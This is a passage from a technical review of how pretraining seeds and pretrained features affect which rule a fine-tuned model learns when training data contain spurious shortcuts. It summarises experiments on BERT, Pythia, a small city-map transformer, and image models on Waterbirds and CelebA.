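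### Repeating the pretraining

None of these experiments changed the pretraining seed, which would help show whether pretraining removes underspecification or relocates it. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating BERT's pretraining would add variation. D'Amour and colleagues then pretrained the large version of BERT (340 million parameters) five times on the same text and fine-tuned each model 20 times per task.

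D'Amour and colleagues tested for a gender shortcut in two of their tasks. In one, a model rates how similar two sentences are. If it rates "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", it has associated the job with men. In the other, the model identifies which person a pronoun refers to, in a sentence that contains enough information to do so without a stereotype. They measured how strongly each model's associations correlated with the share of women in each job in the United States, a correlation that would be about zero for a model that didn't use gender.

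Across seeds, the gender correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 for sentence similarity and from 0.26 to 0.51 for pronouns. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 for pronouns across entirely different types of model, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model. Accuracy on the pronoun task stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% and was almost unrelated to the strength of the gender correlation, so models did not need a strong gender shortcut to be accurate.

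With several fine-tunings of each pretrained model, one can estimate how much of the variance comes from each seed. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{pre}}$ be the variance due to the pretraining seed and $\sigma^2_{\text{fine}}$ the variance between fine-tunings of the same pretrained model. With $n$ fine-tunings per pretrained model, the share due to the pretraining seed is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{pre}}+\sigma^2_{\text{fine}}}\approx\frac{F-1}{F-1+n}$$

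Here $F$ is a standard statistic that compares the variation between pretrained models with the variation within each of them. It is about 1 when the pretraining seed makes no difference. Applying the formula to the $F$ values that D'Amour and colleagues report gives the following shares.

| Measure | $F$ | Share due to the pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MNLI, familiar genres | 1.71 | 3% |
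| Accuracy on HANS | 4.95 | 16% |
| Gender correlation, pronouns | 7.91 | 26% |
| Gender correlation, sentence similarity | 9.66 | 30% |
| Accuracy on MNLI pairs with spelling errors | 25.11 | 55% |

These shares are rough estimates because they come from only five pretrained models. They suggest that the pretraining seed still affects which shortcuts a model uses after full fine-tuning, as relocation predicts, though the fine-tuning seed mattered more on HANS. The shares also don't measure how large the variation is. On MNLI pairs from unfamiliar genres, the pretraining seed accounts for about half the variance, but all 100 models scored between 83.8% and 84.7%.

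D'Amour and colleagues also tested the five pretrained models on StereoSet without fine-tuning. This benchmark combines a score for how often a model ranks sensible sentences above nonsense with a score for how often it ranks the more stereotypical of two sensible sentences first. The five models' combined scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the range across the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, architecture and training data. The scores for ranking sensible sentences above nonsense, which is closer to the pretraining objective, varied less than the stereotype scores.

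In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) extended this to 25 pretraining runs of the smaller standard BERT, each taking about four and a half days on 16 of Google's AI chips. They fine-tuned each model five times and compared the predictions of pairs of models.

| Test | Agreement, same pretraining seed | Agreement, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
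| HANS, pairs where the shortcut fails | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Accuracy on these HANS pairs varied by nearly 20 percentage points depending on the pretraining seed. When the pretraining seed differed, disagreement between models rose from 6.4% to 9.9% on MNLI and from 11.7% to 18.1% on HANS. The rise was larger on HANS in percentage points, but it was about 55% in relative terms on both tests. Most of the disagreement was already present between models that shared a pretraining run, and the pretraining seed seems to have added to it.

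The pretraining seed mattered much more when Sellam and colleagues froze the pretrained weights and trained only a small pronoun classifier on top. Accuracy was about 62.6% for all 25 models, but the gender correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. The average correlations for the 25 pretraining seeds had a spread of 0.11, compared with an expected 0.05 if the pretraining seed made no difference. To confirm this, they trained 25 new classifiers on each of five pretrained models. Four of the five gave fairly similar results, but the other clearly differed, with an average correlation of 0.57 compared with 0.37 for one of the four. The pretraining seed probably mattered more here because, with the pretrained weights frozen, the fine-tuning seed could change only how the classifier used the features.

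Sellam and colleagues also continued pretraining each model on text with male and female pronouns randomly swapped. This reduced the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26, but the correlations for individual models still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. So the strength of the shortcut depended on both the pretraining text and the seed.

Unlike BERT, current language models predict the next word. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released ten pretraining runs of such models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly stable. Performance improved with model size in the same way whatever the seed, and accuracy on standard benchmarks was similar across seeds at each size. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, both at the largest size and with sudden spikes in training loss.

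Seeds with similar accuracy often gave different answers. On two science benchmarks, the agreement between seeds had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For questions with four equally common answers, two seeds would then choose the same answer about 62.5% of the time. Van der Wal and colleagues also saw large variation in gender bias, but they attribute it to unreliable benchmarks. They did not test fine-tuned models or set out to test which of two rules a model had learned, so their stability result applies to general ability and provides little evidence about underspecification.

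### 278 pretrainings of a small model

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports the largest experiment on the pretraining seed. Yang and Park made repeated pretraining feasible by using a six-layer transformer and an artificial world of 5,175 cities. The model receives each city only as a code number, without its coordinates. Its pretraining text consists of geometric statements about the cities, such as the distance between two of them. To predict these statements well, the model has to build something like a map.

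Yang and Park pretrained this model 278 times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each copy on the new task of giving the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test examples combined cities from both groups. A model can fit the fine-tuning data by treating the two groups separately, but it needs a shared map to do well on the test. Answers within 10 degrees of the true angle count as correct.

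The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but test accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. Random answers would score 6%, and always giving the most common angle would score 10%. Yang and Park count a run as generalising across the groups only if it scores above 20.5%, and 216 of the 278 runs fell short. Of the rest, 47 scored up to 30%, 12 scored between 30% and 40%, and 3 scored above 40%. These are the highest scores each run reached during fine-tuning, so a developer without cross-group test data would probably get lower scores.

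None of the measures a developer would normally check distinguished the runs that generalised well. Median accuracy on held-out examples from within a group was 89%, and runs that failed across groups often did as well on these examples as runs that succeeded. Lower pretraining loss was only weakly correlated with better generalisation ($r=-0.41$). Of the 27 runs with the lowest loss, 2 scored at least 30%, about as many as would be expected from 27 runs chosen at random. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point in pretraining where each first reached a fixed loss, which was the same for all of them. Accuracy still ranged from 8% to 45%, and the models ranked in a similar order to their fully pretrained versions.

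To compare the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, Yang and Park took 43 pretrained models at random and fine-tuned each one ten times. The standard deviation was 3.6 percentage points between pretrained models and 2.1 between fine-tunings of the same model. The pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance. It accounted for 89.9% in another set of seven models with 14 fine-tunings each, but Yang and Park had chosen those seven to span the whole range of outcomes, which inflates the share. The 73.6% figure is the better estimate for a typical run, but more than three-quarters of all runs failed to generalise, so some of this variance must be between models that all failed.

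To separate the effects of the initial weights and the data order, Yang and Park pretrained 90 new models, pairing the initial weights of each of ten runs with the data orders of the other nine. A run's original score predicted neither how its initial weights performed with other data orders ($r=-0.12$) nor how its data order performed with other initial weights ($r=0.02$). The outcome seems to depend on the combination, so a developer could not reuse a good set of initial weights and expect a good model. But they trained each combination only once, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect of the seed.

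### Moving a representation from one model to another

Yang and Park argue that different seeds produce different internal maps of the cities, and that the map determines what fine-tuning can achieve. They tested this by altering the map. In one experiment, they added each city's true coordinates to the network's internal activations, through a learned linear transformation, during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the cross-group test rose from 17% to 90%.

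The coordinates helped because their geometry was correct, not just because they gave each city a consistent label. When Yang and Park assigned the coordinates to the wrong cities, the labels stayed consistent but the geometry was wrong. Accuracy stayed at 17%, although these models still scored 87% on within-group examples. A good map is therefore sufficient for the task, but this experiment does not show that differences between maps explain why ordinary runs differ.

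For that, they transferred the map of a good run into a bad one. Call the good model the teacher and the bad one the recipient. They continued the recipient's pretraining on ordinary pretraining text and added a penalty for the difference between the two models' activations after the fifth layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RD}}(\theta)=\lVert h_5(x;\theta)-h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}})\rVert^2$$

Here $h_5(x;\theta)$ is the activation of the model with weights $\theta$ on input $x$. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the recipient on the angle task with the penalty still on. They call this representation distillation. For comparison, they used the usual kind of distillation, training the same recipients to match the teacher's predictions on the same text.

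| Cross-group accuracy after fine-tuning | Recipient 1 | Recipient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 10% | 8% |
| Matching the teacher's predictions | 7% | 7% |
| Matching the teacher's activations | 28% | 27% |

Matching the predictions brought the recipients closer to the teacher's behaviour but did not help them generalise after fine-tuning. Two models can give nearly the same outputs on the pretraining data and still respond differently to the same fine-tuning, so a test that compares only those outputs can miss the difference. The two networks in the theory section similarly gave identical outputs for a blue square and then learned opposite rules.

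With 274 different teachers for one recipient, the recipient's accuracy rose with the quality of the teacher ($r=0.70$), measured as the teacher's accuracy after a modified form of fine-tuning that limits changes to its map. In a smaller comparison with 29 teachers, the teachers' accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning did not predict the benefit to the recipient ($r=-0.21$). Yang and Park's explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning also reshapes the map, so the resulting accuracy reflects more than the map alone. Distillation left the recipients far below the 90% that the true coordinates allowed, so it transferred only part of what a model needs.

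Fine-tuning could not easily repair a bad map. In one variant, Yang and Park removed from pretraining every statement that related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. None of the 30 fine-tuning runs from these models generalised across the groups. Supplying the missing statements after pretraining also failed in all 25 runs, although the same data would have settled the question during pretraining. Distillation from a teacher with a shared map raised accuracy to 32%. In the linear models in the theory section, by contrast, a single counterexample in the task data was enough to determine the rule.

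### Fine-tuning that limits changes to the representation

Runs with poor maps still fit the fine-tuning data, and Yang and Park found signs that these runs did so by changing their maps. Across 276 runs, those whose weights changed more during fine-tuning tended to generalise worse ($r=-0.40$). The extra change was in the layers up to the fifth, which carry the map, while the last layer changed about equally in good and bad runs.

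They therefore fine-tuned all 278 models again with the same kind of penalty, but used each model's own earlier activations as the target. They updated the target at regular intervals, so the map could still change, but more slowly. Models with poor maps could no longer fit the task well. Within-group accuracy had been near its ceiling for most runs. It now ranged from 10% to 86%, and its correlation with cross-group accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.67.

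This gives a developer a possible warning from ordinary held-out data. After the restricted fine-tuning, within-group accuracy separated the runs that generalised from those that did not with an AUC of 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen run that generalised would score higher than one that did not about 95% of the time. The method mostly identifies bad runs rather than fixing them. In a test of a stricter version with a fixed target, two models from the worst group stayed near chance at every penalty strength, while two better ones improved to between 30% and 40%. The method also assumes that the task needs no new representation. This is true of the angle task because the cities do not move, but a developer with a real task may not know whether it holds.

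### From a six-layer model to large ones

Yang and Park repeated the distillation test on real language models, using the public pretraining runs of Pythia, ten at 160 million parameters and ten at 410 million. They fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country the city is in. They then tested whether the models could name the country of people whose city they had learned but whose country they had never had to infer. Chance accuracy was 5%. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the ten smaller models and from 30% to 54% across the ten larger ones.

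At the smaller size, Yang and Park distilled the activations of a strong model into the weakest one at layer 10 of 12. Accuracy rose from 22% to 40%, while a control that kept the model close to its own original activations reached only 26%. At the larger size, distillation at layers 20 and 22 of 24 clearly beat the control in 22 of 24 combinations of teacher, recipient, layer and penalty strength. Distillation at earlier layers added little or did harm. They chose the deeper layers and weaker penalties after a first attempt at the larger size failed.

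This replication supports the claim that a transferable representation affects fine-tuning in language models trained on ordinary text, but it is much weaker evidence that the pretraining seed dominates. The ranges across the ten models come from a single fine-tuning seed, so they can't be used to divide the variance as Yang and Park did for the small model. Two of the ten larger models may also be the outliers that van der Wal and colleagues identified, in which case faulty training could explain some of the range.

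There are other reasons not to apply the figure of 73.6% to large models. The small transformer has fewer than two million parameters, and most of its runs failed. Seeds may matter most when a model is only just able to learn something. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) describes this problem for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), where the initial weights or the order of the data can change benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points. Those models fail even simple two-step reasoning. A larger model might learn the shared map in every run, and the pretraining seed would then matter much less for this task. The BERT results also suggest that the pretraining seed accounts for a smaller share of the variance, at least on HANS, where the fine-tuning seed accounted for most of it.

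Stable benchmark scores are poor evidence that underspecification disappears with scale. Van der Wal and colleagues found that simple classifiers could extract similar amounts of linguistic information from the Pythia models whatever the seed. But in Yang and Park's models, simple summaries of the internal map, including how well the coordinates could be read from it, barely predicted which models would generalise. The Pythia models also differed after fine-tuning, with a wider range at 410 million parameters than at 160 million.

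Allen-Zhu argues that artificial tasks can be a better guide to large models than noisy experiments at moderate scale, and reports that early results from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters match findings from such tasks. But those findings concern which architectures work best, so they do not show that the effect of the seed on artificial tasks carries over to large models.

Direct evidence would require pretraining a large model several times and fine-tuning each copy. The closest example van der Wal and colleagues cite is a 2024 project in which Madaan and colleagues pretrained ten models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 design on 210 billion tokens but had not released them. Yang and Park say it is unknown whether their own result holds for larger pretraining runs.

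## Pretrained and from-scratch models on data with a known shortcut

To test whether pretraining makes a model more likely to learn the intended rule, researchers take data with a known shortcut and compare pretrained models with models trained from scratch. Repeated runs alone don't show this because they only measure how much models vary.

In an early comparison across seven language datasets, *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that pretraining helped when models were trained on one kind of text and tested on another. On a sentence-similarity task, an older type of network with only its word vectors pretrained lost more than 35% of its performance when the genre changed. RoBERTa, a successor of BERT pretrained on about ten times as much text, did slightly better on the new genre than on the old one. BERT, trained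 on MNLI pairs from telephone conversations, scored 81.4% on telephone pairs and 82.3% on pairs from letters. Larger versions of BERT lost at least as much as smaller ones, so size alone did not explain the benefit.

These tests changed the topic, style and vocabulary of the text. A model that relied on word overlap could still pass them if the shortcut also worked in the new genre.

### Rare counterexamples in language data

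In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested models on data where the shortcut fails. They fine-tuned models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. They also fine-tuned models to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, using QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora. Questions in QQP that share the same words usually have the same meaning. They tested these models on PAWS, which contains pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped.

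The table gives average accuracy over five seeds, in percent. The from-scratch model has the same design as BERT-base but starts from random weights.

| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, from scratch | None | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
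| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

A model that always follows the shortcut scores 50% on HANS. RoBERTa-large scored 77.1%, so even if it got every pair right where the shortcut works, it got at least 54.2% right where the shortcut fails. For BERT-base, the same calculation gives at least 25%. More pretraining text and larger models both helped on HANS but made almost no difference on PAWS, where BERT-base did worse than the model trained from scratch.

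Pretraining did not make the runs more alike on HANS. The standard deviation across seeds was 3.4 percentage points for BERT-base and 0.2 for the from-scratch model, whose runs all stayed near chance.

Tu and colleagues attribute the gains to the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. They counted 727 MNLI pairs in which the first sentence contains every word of the second but does not imply it. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, perhaps because they matched words more strictly. By either count, these pairs are less than 0.2% of the 393,000 in the training set.

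To test the explanation, Tu and colleagues removed MNLI pairs in which the first sentence does not imply the second, starting with those with the highest word overlap, and fine-tuned the models again. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily as they removed more pairs. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance, like models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause a comparable drop.

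After the removal, the data contained little evidence against the shortcut, and even with pretraining on up to 160 GB of text, most of these models did not rely on grammar over word overlap. This is evidence against the hypothesis that pretraining removes underspecification, at least for models of that period. But the removed 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, roughly 35 times as many as the 727 clear counterexamples. The models may therefore also have learned from pairs with high but incomplete overlap, so the test does not isolate the effect of the 727.

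In a second experiment that better isolates the effect of the counterexamples, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on QQP together with other language datasets, which raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. When they removed 228 counterexamples from QQP, accuracy fell to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% when they removed 228 examples at random. Removing 727 counterexamples from MNLI, one of the added datasets, made no more difference than removing random pairs. Most of the benefit of the extra datasets therefore came from better use of the 228 counterexamples in QQP.

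The results on the three versions of the HANS shortcut fit this explanation less well. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples contradict only the broadest version, in which the words of the second sentence are scattered through the first. BERT-base scored 75.8% on that version, 59.1% when the second sentence was a complete grammatical unit of the first, and 52.7% when it was an unbroken stretch of the first. RoBERTa-base scored 88.5%, 70.0% and 63.9%, respectively. Tu and colleagues conclude that more pretraining text helps mainly where counterexamples are common, but RoBERTa-base gained 11 to 13 points over BERT-base on all three versions, so the additional text apparently also helped where MNLI has very few counterexamples.

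Models are at a disadvantage on PAWS because QQP has only 247 counterexamples and the rule that PAWS requires is harder to learn. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on HANS, all of them quickly reached 100% accuracy. With the same number of PAWS examples (11,990), accuracy rose slowly and reached only about 90%. PAWS sentences are also longer, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 in HANS.

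Models also take longer to learn from rare examples. BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs (passes through the training data), but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. With this longer fine-tuning it reached 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work that used the usual short fine-tuning, although MNLI accuracy differed by only half a point. A developer who stopped training when MNLI accuracy levelled off would miss much of the improvement on HANS.

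### Birds on the wrong background

Image models also seem to benefit from pretraining when counterexamples are rare. Waterbirds is a dataset of photographed birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In about 95% of the 4,795 training images, the background matches the bird. The exceptions are 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned networks pretrained on either the standard ImageNet (1.3 million images) or a larger version (12.8 million). All the networks in the table fit the Waterbirds training images perfectly. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test images, in percent.

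| Network | Standard ImageNet | Larger ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Tiny | 50.7 | 78.5 |
| Swin-Base | 61.7 | 87.5 |
| DeiT-III-Small | 65.1 | 76.2 |
| DeiT-III-Base | 69.6 | 82.5 |
| BiT, small | 63.5 | 75.1 |
| BiT, large | 60.3 | 80.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 63.2 | 69.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 66.1 | 76.7 |

Swin and DeiT-III are vision transformers, while BiT and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks. The larger pretraining set raised worst-group accuracy by 6 to 28 points. Larger networks did better in all four families after pretraining on the larger set, but not consistently after pretraining on the standard one. The best vision transformer that Ghosal and Li tested reached 89.3%.

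Ghosal and Li also trained networks on Waterbirds from scratch, and their worst-group accuracy was at most 0.1%. Comparing these networks with the pretrained ones exaggerates the effect of pretraining on shortcuts, because the from-scratch networks had hardly learned to recognise the birds. Their average accuracy on the test images was between 54% and 73%, while a model that always predicted "landbird" would score more than 75%. The differences between pretrained networks are therefore more informative.

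*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) found that larger pretrained networks did better on the worst groups of Waterbirds and MNLI. Larger networks trained from scratch did no better than smaller ones, which suggests that size helps mainly by letting a network benefit more from pretraining. On CelebA, the size of the pretrained network made no clear difference.

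The features also improve with more pretraining data. In *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) froze pretrained networks and trained only a linear classifier on Waterbirds. For one vision transformer, worst-group accuracy was 66.7% after pretraining on ImageNet, 78.9% after pretraining on a larger set of hashtag-labelled images, and 87.1% after pretraining on the hashtag set and then ImageNet. The largest network reached 90.1%. But Mehta and colleagues chose the training settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which a developer could not do without knowing the shortcut.

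As in the language experiments, the benefit of pretraining depended on the counterexamples. When Ghosal and Li removed 90% of the waterbirds on land, leaving about five, a BiT network fell to nearly chance on its worst group. A vision transformer did better at every level of removal but also declined. They also shrank the whole training set without changing its proportions. The worst-group accuracy of DeiT-III-Base fell from 82.5% with all the images to 71.7% with a quarter and 60.6% with a tenth. The shortcut was equally reliable in all three sets, so the number of counterexamples matters as well as their share, although the smaller sets also contained fewer ordinary examples.

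### Shifts on which pretraining gains almost nothing

Cohen-Wang and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in 2024. Their theorem for linear models led them to expect pretraining to help only when the test data contain something new. They tested this on four altered versions of ImageNet, two of which contain a new kind of image.

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
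|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a colour tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | Close to zero |
| Class frequencies | 500 of the 1,000 classes make up 20% of the images | The same classes make up 80% | Close to zero |
| Unseen tint | No tint | Random tint | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Substantial |

They fine-tuned CLIP and another pretrained vision transformer in several ways and compared them with the same kind of network trained from scratch. Effective robustness excludes any gain that higher ordinary accuracy predicts.

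Cohen-Wang and colleagues then compared 55 pretrained models with 78 trained from scratch, using natural shifts. Some pretrained models showed large gains on sketches of ImageNet objects. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs closely resembling the original, no pretrained model exceeded 1.80% effective robustness, although the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion captioned images. The ImageNet-V2 result is weak evidence about shortcuts, because the dataset was not built around one. They suggest that its images may simply be harder.

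To separate the two kinds of shift within natural data, they trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from shifted ones. They counted a shifted image as in-support if the classifier gave it a reasonable probability of coming from ImageNet. For both sketches and other artistic renditions, pretrained models gained much more on the out-of-support images, even after an adjustment for difficulty. But only 162 of about 51,000 sketches counted as in-support, so the estimate for in-support sketches is rough.

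Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested whether pretraining and remedies for biased data help in different ways. On satellite photographs, they combined a pretrained network with last-layer retraining on balanced data. The two methods corrected largely different mistakes, and the combination had the highest effective robustness.

### Sixty-four photographs

On CelebA, CLIP fine-tuned on the standard training images showed little effective robustness over models trained from scratch. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then replaced the training set of more than 160,000 photographs with 64 pictures, all of women. Half were originals, and half were copies in which an image editor had changed blond hair to brown or black, or dark hair to blond. They kept only the edits inside the hair region, so nothing else could predict the label.

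CLIP fine-tuned on these 64 pictures was more robust than CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA and also had high ordinary accuracy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged over 64 random sets of pictures, so the result did not depend on a lucky selection. Networks trained from scratch on edited pictures were also robust, but needed many more of them to reach similar accuracy. Selecting equal numbers of blond and non-blond women without editing any pictures also worked, though less well.

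The edited set contains no men, so a model has to extend what it learns about women's hair to men, and the pretrained network did this better than the ones trained from scratch. In the theorem's terms, removing the men turned an in-support problem into an out-of-support one. A model trained on the original CelebA can learn that gender helps predict hair colour. The edited set provides no evidence about gender, so a pretrained model's behaviour on men depends on its pretrained weights.

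The developer still has to supply the intended rule. They must know that hair is what matters in order to edit only the hair, but they do not need a list of the possible shortcuts.

### Why a few counterexamples can make pretraining matter

The two sets of results appear to conflict. According to the theorem, starting weights have no effect where the data determine the answer. Tu and colleagues found gains from pretraining exactly where the data include counterexamples to the shortcut, and those gains disappeared when they removed enough of the counterexamples.

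Part of the difference could come from Tu and colleagues' use of plain accuracy, since pretrained models are also more accurate on MNLI. But higher MNLI accuracy does not by itself bring higher HANS accuracy. ESIM, another model without pretraining in their comparison, scored 10 points higher than the from-scratch BERT on MNLI and slightly lower on HANS. Longer fine-tuning also raised BERT-base's HANS accuracy by almost 9 points while barely changing its MNLI accuracy. Two models are too few to fit a baseline for effective robustness, but some of the gain on HANS would probably remain under that measure.

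Cohen-Wang and colleagues discuss the conflict in an appendix. In a variant of the spurious-tint experiment, 90% of the training images had the tint of their class, rather than 50%, and pretrained models did show some effective robustness. They argue that when randomly tinted images become rare, the shift is "close" to an out-of-support one, and a pretrained model can extrapolate better from the few it has seen. They think the same happens in Tu and colleagues' experiments, and that pretraining helps there to a limited extent but does not correct the underlying bias in the dataset.

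This is plausible, but it does not specify how rare the counterexamples must be. The next table compares the cases, though the measures of gain differ between rows.

| Training data | Counterexamples | Share of the data | Gain from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 90% class-specific tint | About 130,000 | 10% | Some effective robustness |
| Waterbirds | 240 | 5% | 6 to 28 points from a larger pretraining set |
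| CelebA | 1,387 | 0.85% | Little effective robustness |
| MNLI | 727 | 0.2% | 13 to 27 points on HANS |
| QQP | 247 | 0.07% | −4.5 to 2 points on PAWS |

Neither the number of counterexamples nor their share predicts the gain from pretraining. The difficulty of the intended rule probably also matters. A network trained from scratch on CelebA can learn what blond hair looks like from more than 160,000 photographs, so pretraining has less to add. It is much harder to learn from MNLI alone which noun is the subject of a sentence. On PAWS, a few hundred examples may be too few even for a pretrained model.

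### Limited data in a linear model

The theorem allows for this because it concerns the subspace spanned by the training inputs. A test input of the same kind as the training inputs can still lie partly outside that subspace, particularly when a model has many more weights than training examples. For example, BERT-base has 110 million weights, and MNLI has 393,000 training pairs.

To illustrate this with the red-square example from the theory section, suppose the training data contain $k$ blue squares, each with a unique scratch. Each scratch has its own input coordinate, which is 2 on that square and 0 elsewhere. The model can now fit a blue square either by learning that shape matters or by memorising the scratch.

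With squared error, training again ends at the nearest zero-error solution. Let $s_0$ be the starting value of $w_1-w_2$, and let the weights on the scratches start at zero. The output for a new blue square without a familiar scratch is then

$$s=\frac{2(s_0+k)}{k+2}$$

The right output is 2.

| Blue squares in training | Start favours colour ($s_0=-2$) | Neutral start ($s_0=0$) | Start favours shape ($s_0=2$) |
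|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −0.67 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.92 | 1.96 | 2 |

All these models fit their training data exactly. With one blue square in the training data, the model whose starting weights favoured colour has largely memorised the scratch, and it misclassifies the next blue square. With a hundred blue squares, the starting weights hardly matter. Pretraining can therefore affect performance under an in-support shift when there are few counterexamples, but the effect shrinks as their number grows.

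Real networks memorise rare examples. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that small sets of neurons strongly affect a network's training accuracy on minority groups but have little effect on the majority. The gap between training and test accuracy is also wider for the minority groups. So perfect training accuracy on the counterexamples to the shortcut is poor evidence that a network has learned the rule they illustrate.

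### What pretrained features add

BERT may be more like a model that starts with no preference but has features that make the intended rule easier to learn. It does not behave like the model that starts with a preference for shape, which would do well even without counterexamples. Most of the pretrained models that Tu and colleagues tested fell to near chance once the clearest counterexamples were removed.

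In the linear example, this means making the scratches less prominent relative to shape. If each scratch has value 0.5, a single blue square moves a neutral model's output for new blue squares from 0 to 1.78, compared with 0.67 if each scratch has value 2. With no blue squares, the output is still 0. This kind of pretraining doesn't settle the choice between shape and scratches without counterexamples, but it greatly reduces the number needed.

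In a deep network, pretraining can supply such features. Two sentence pairs that both swap subject and object but use different words may have little in common in an untrained network. If BERT already represents subjects and objects, the pairs share a feature, and what the model learns from one carries over to the other. Tu and colleagues' results fit this account, though they did not examine the features directly.

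Training time has a similar effect. Tu and colleagues found that the average loss on high-overlap counterexamples took more than 15 epochs to approach zero, well after accuracy on MNLI had levelled off. Starting weights can also matter when training stops early. In the spurious tint experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues initialised CLIP's final layer from text descriptions of the classes and then used a low learning rate or few epochs. The model kept substantial effective robustness even though the shift was in-support. These settings generally gave lower accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images, so a developer selecting for ordinary accuracy would not choose them.

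So Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule of thumb fits best when the task data contain enough counterexamples for a network without pretraining to learn from. When there are fewer, pretraining can help a model choose the intended rule, but mostly by making better use of the evidence in the task data. This supports the third possibility from the introduction, that the task data still largely determine which rule the model learns.

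### Newer language models

Tu and colleagues studied models from 2018 and 2019, and later models are far larger. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) ran a related test on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with more than 60 times as many parameters as BERT-base. They first fine-tuned it on different amounts of MNLI, up to nearly the whole set, then trained it further on sentence pairs that another copy of Llama-2 had written.

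In one version of this extra data, the first sentence contained all the second's words if and only if it implied the second, so word overlap matched the label perfectly. As training continued, accuracy on the HANS pairs that contradict the broadest version of the shortcut dropped towards zero. Earlier fine-tuning on MNLI, which has a few hundred counterexamples, did not prevent this.

The result agrees with the removal test but is not equivalent to it. Zhang and Pavlick used a model to generate each pair to fit a label chosen in advance, and did not filter the pairs for correctness. If some labels were wrong, the shortcut fit the data better than the right rule did, and the failure would be partly structural. They also had no from-scratch model for comparison. Training on synthetic data without the deliberate bias did not consistently make the model worse on HANS, although further training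 on real MNLI pairs usually helped more or did less harm.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, tested three common post-training methods on a range of synthetic tasks with a spurious correlation of either 10% or 90%. The models often but not always did worse at 90%. Two methods that learn from preferences between answers were relatively robust on mathematical reasoning, but no method was best on every task. So the choice of training data and method still affected how much these pretrained models relied on shortcuts.

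## Tests in which the training data fit two rules equally well

Most of the training sets in the previous section contained some counterexamples to the shortcut, so a model's score depended on its prior and on how well it used those examples. Researchers can measure the prior more directly by leaving the counterexamples out. They train a model on data that two rules fit perfectly, such as red squares and blue circles, and test it on items for which the rules predict different labels, such as blue squares and red circles.

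With two possible labels, every test answer follows exactly one of the rules. The model's preference for rule $h_1$ over rule $h_2$ is the share of test items on which it gives the same label as $h_1$. This share is 1 if the model always follows $h_1$ and 0 if it always follows $h_2$. The training labels favour neither rule, so a consistent preference must come from the architecture, the training method or the pretraining. Comparing models with different pretraining shows how much the pretraining contributes.

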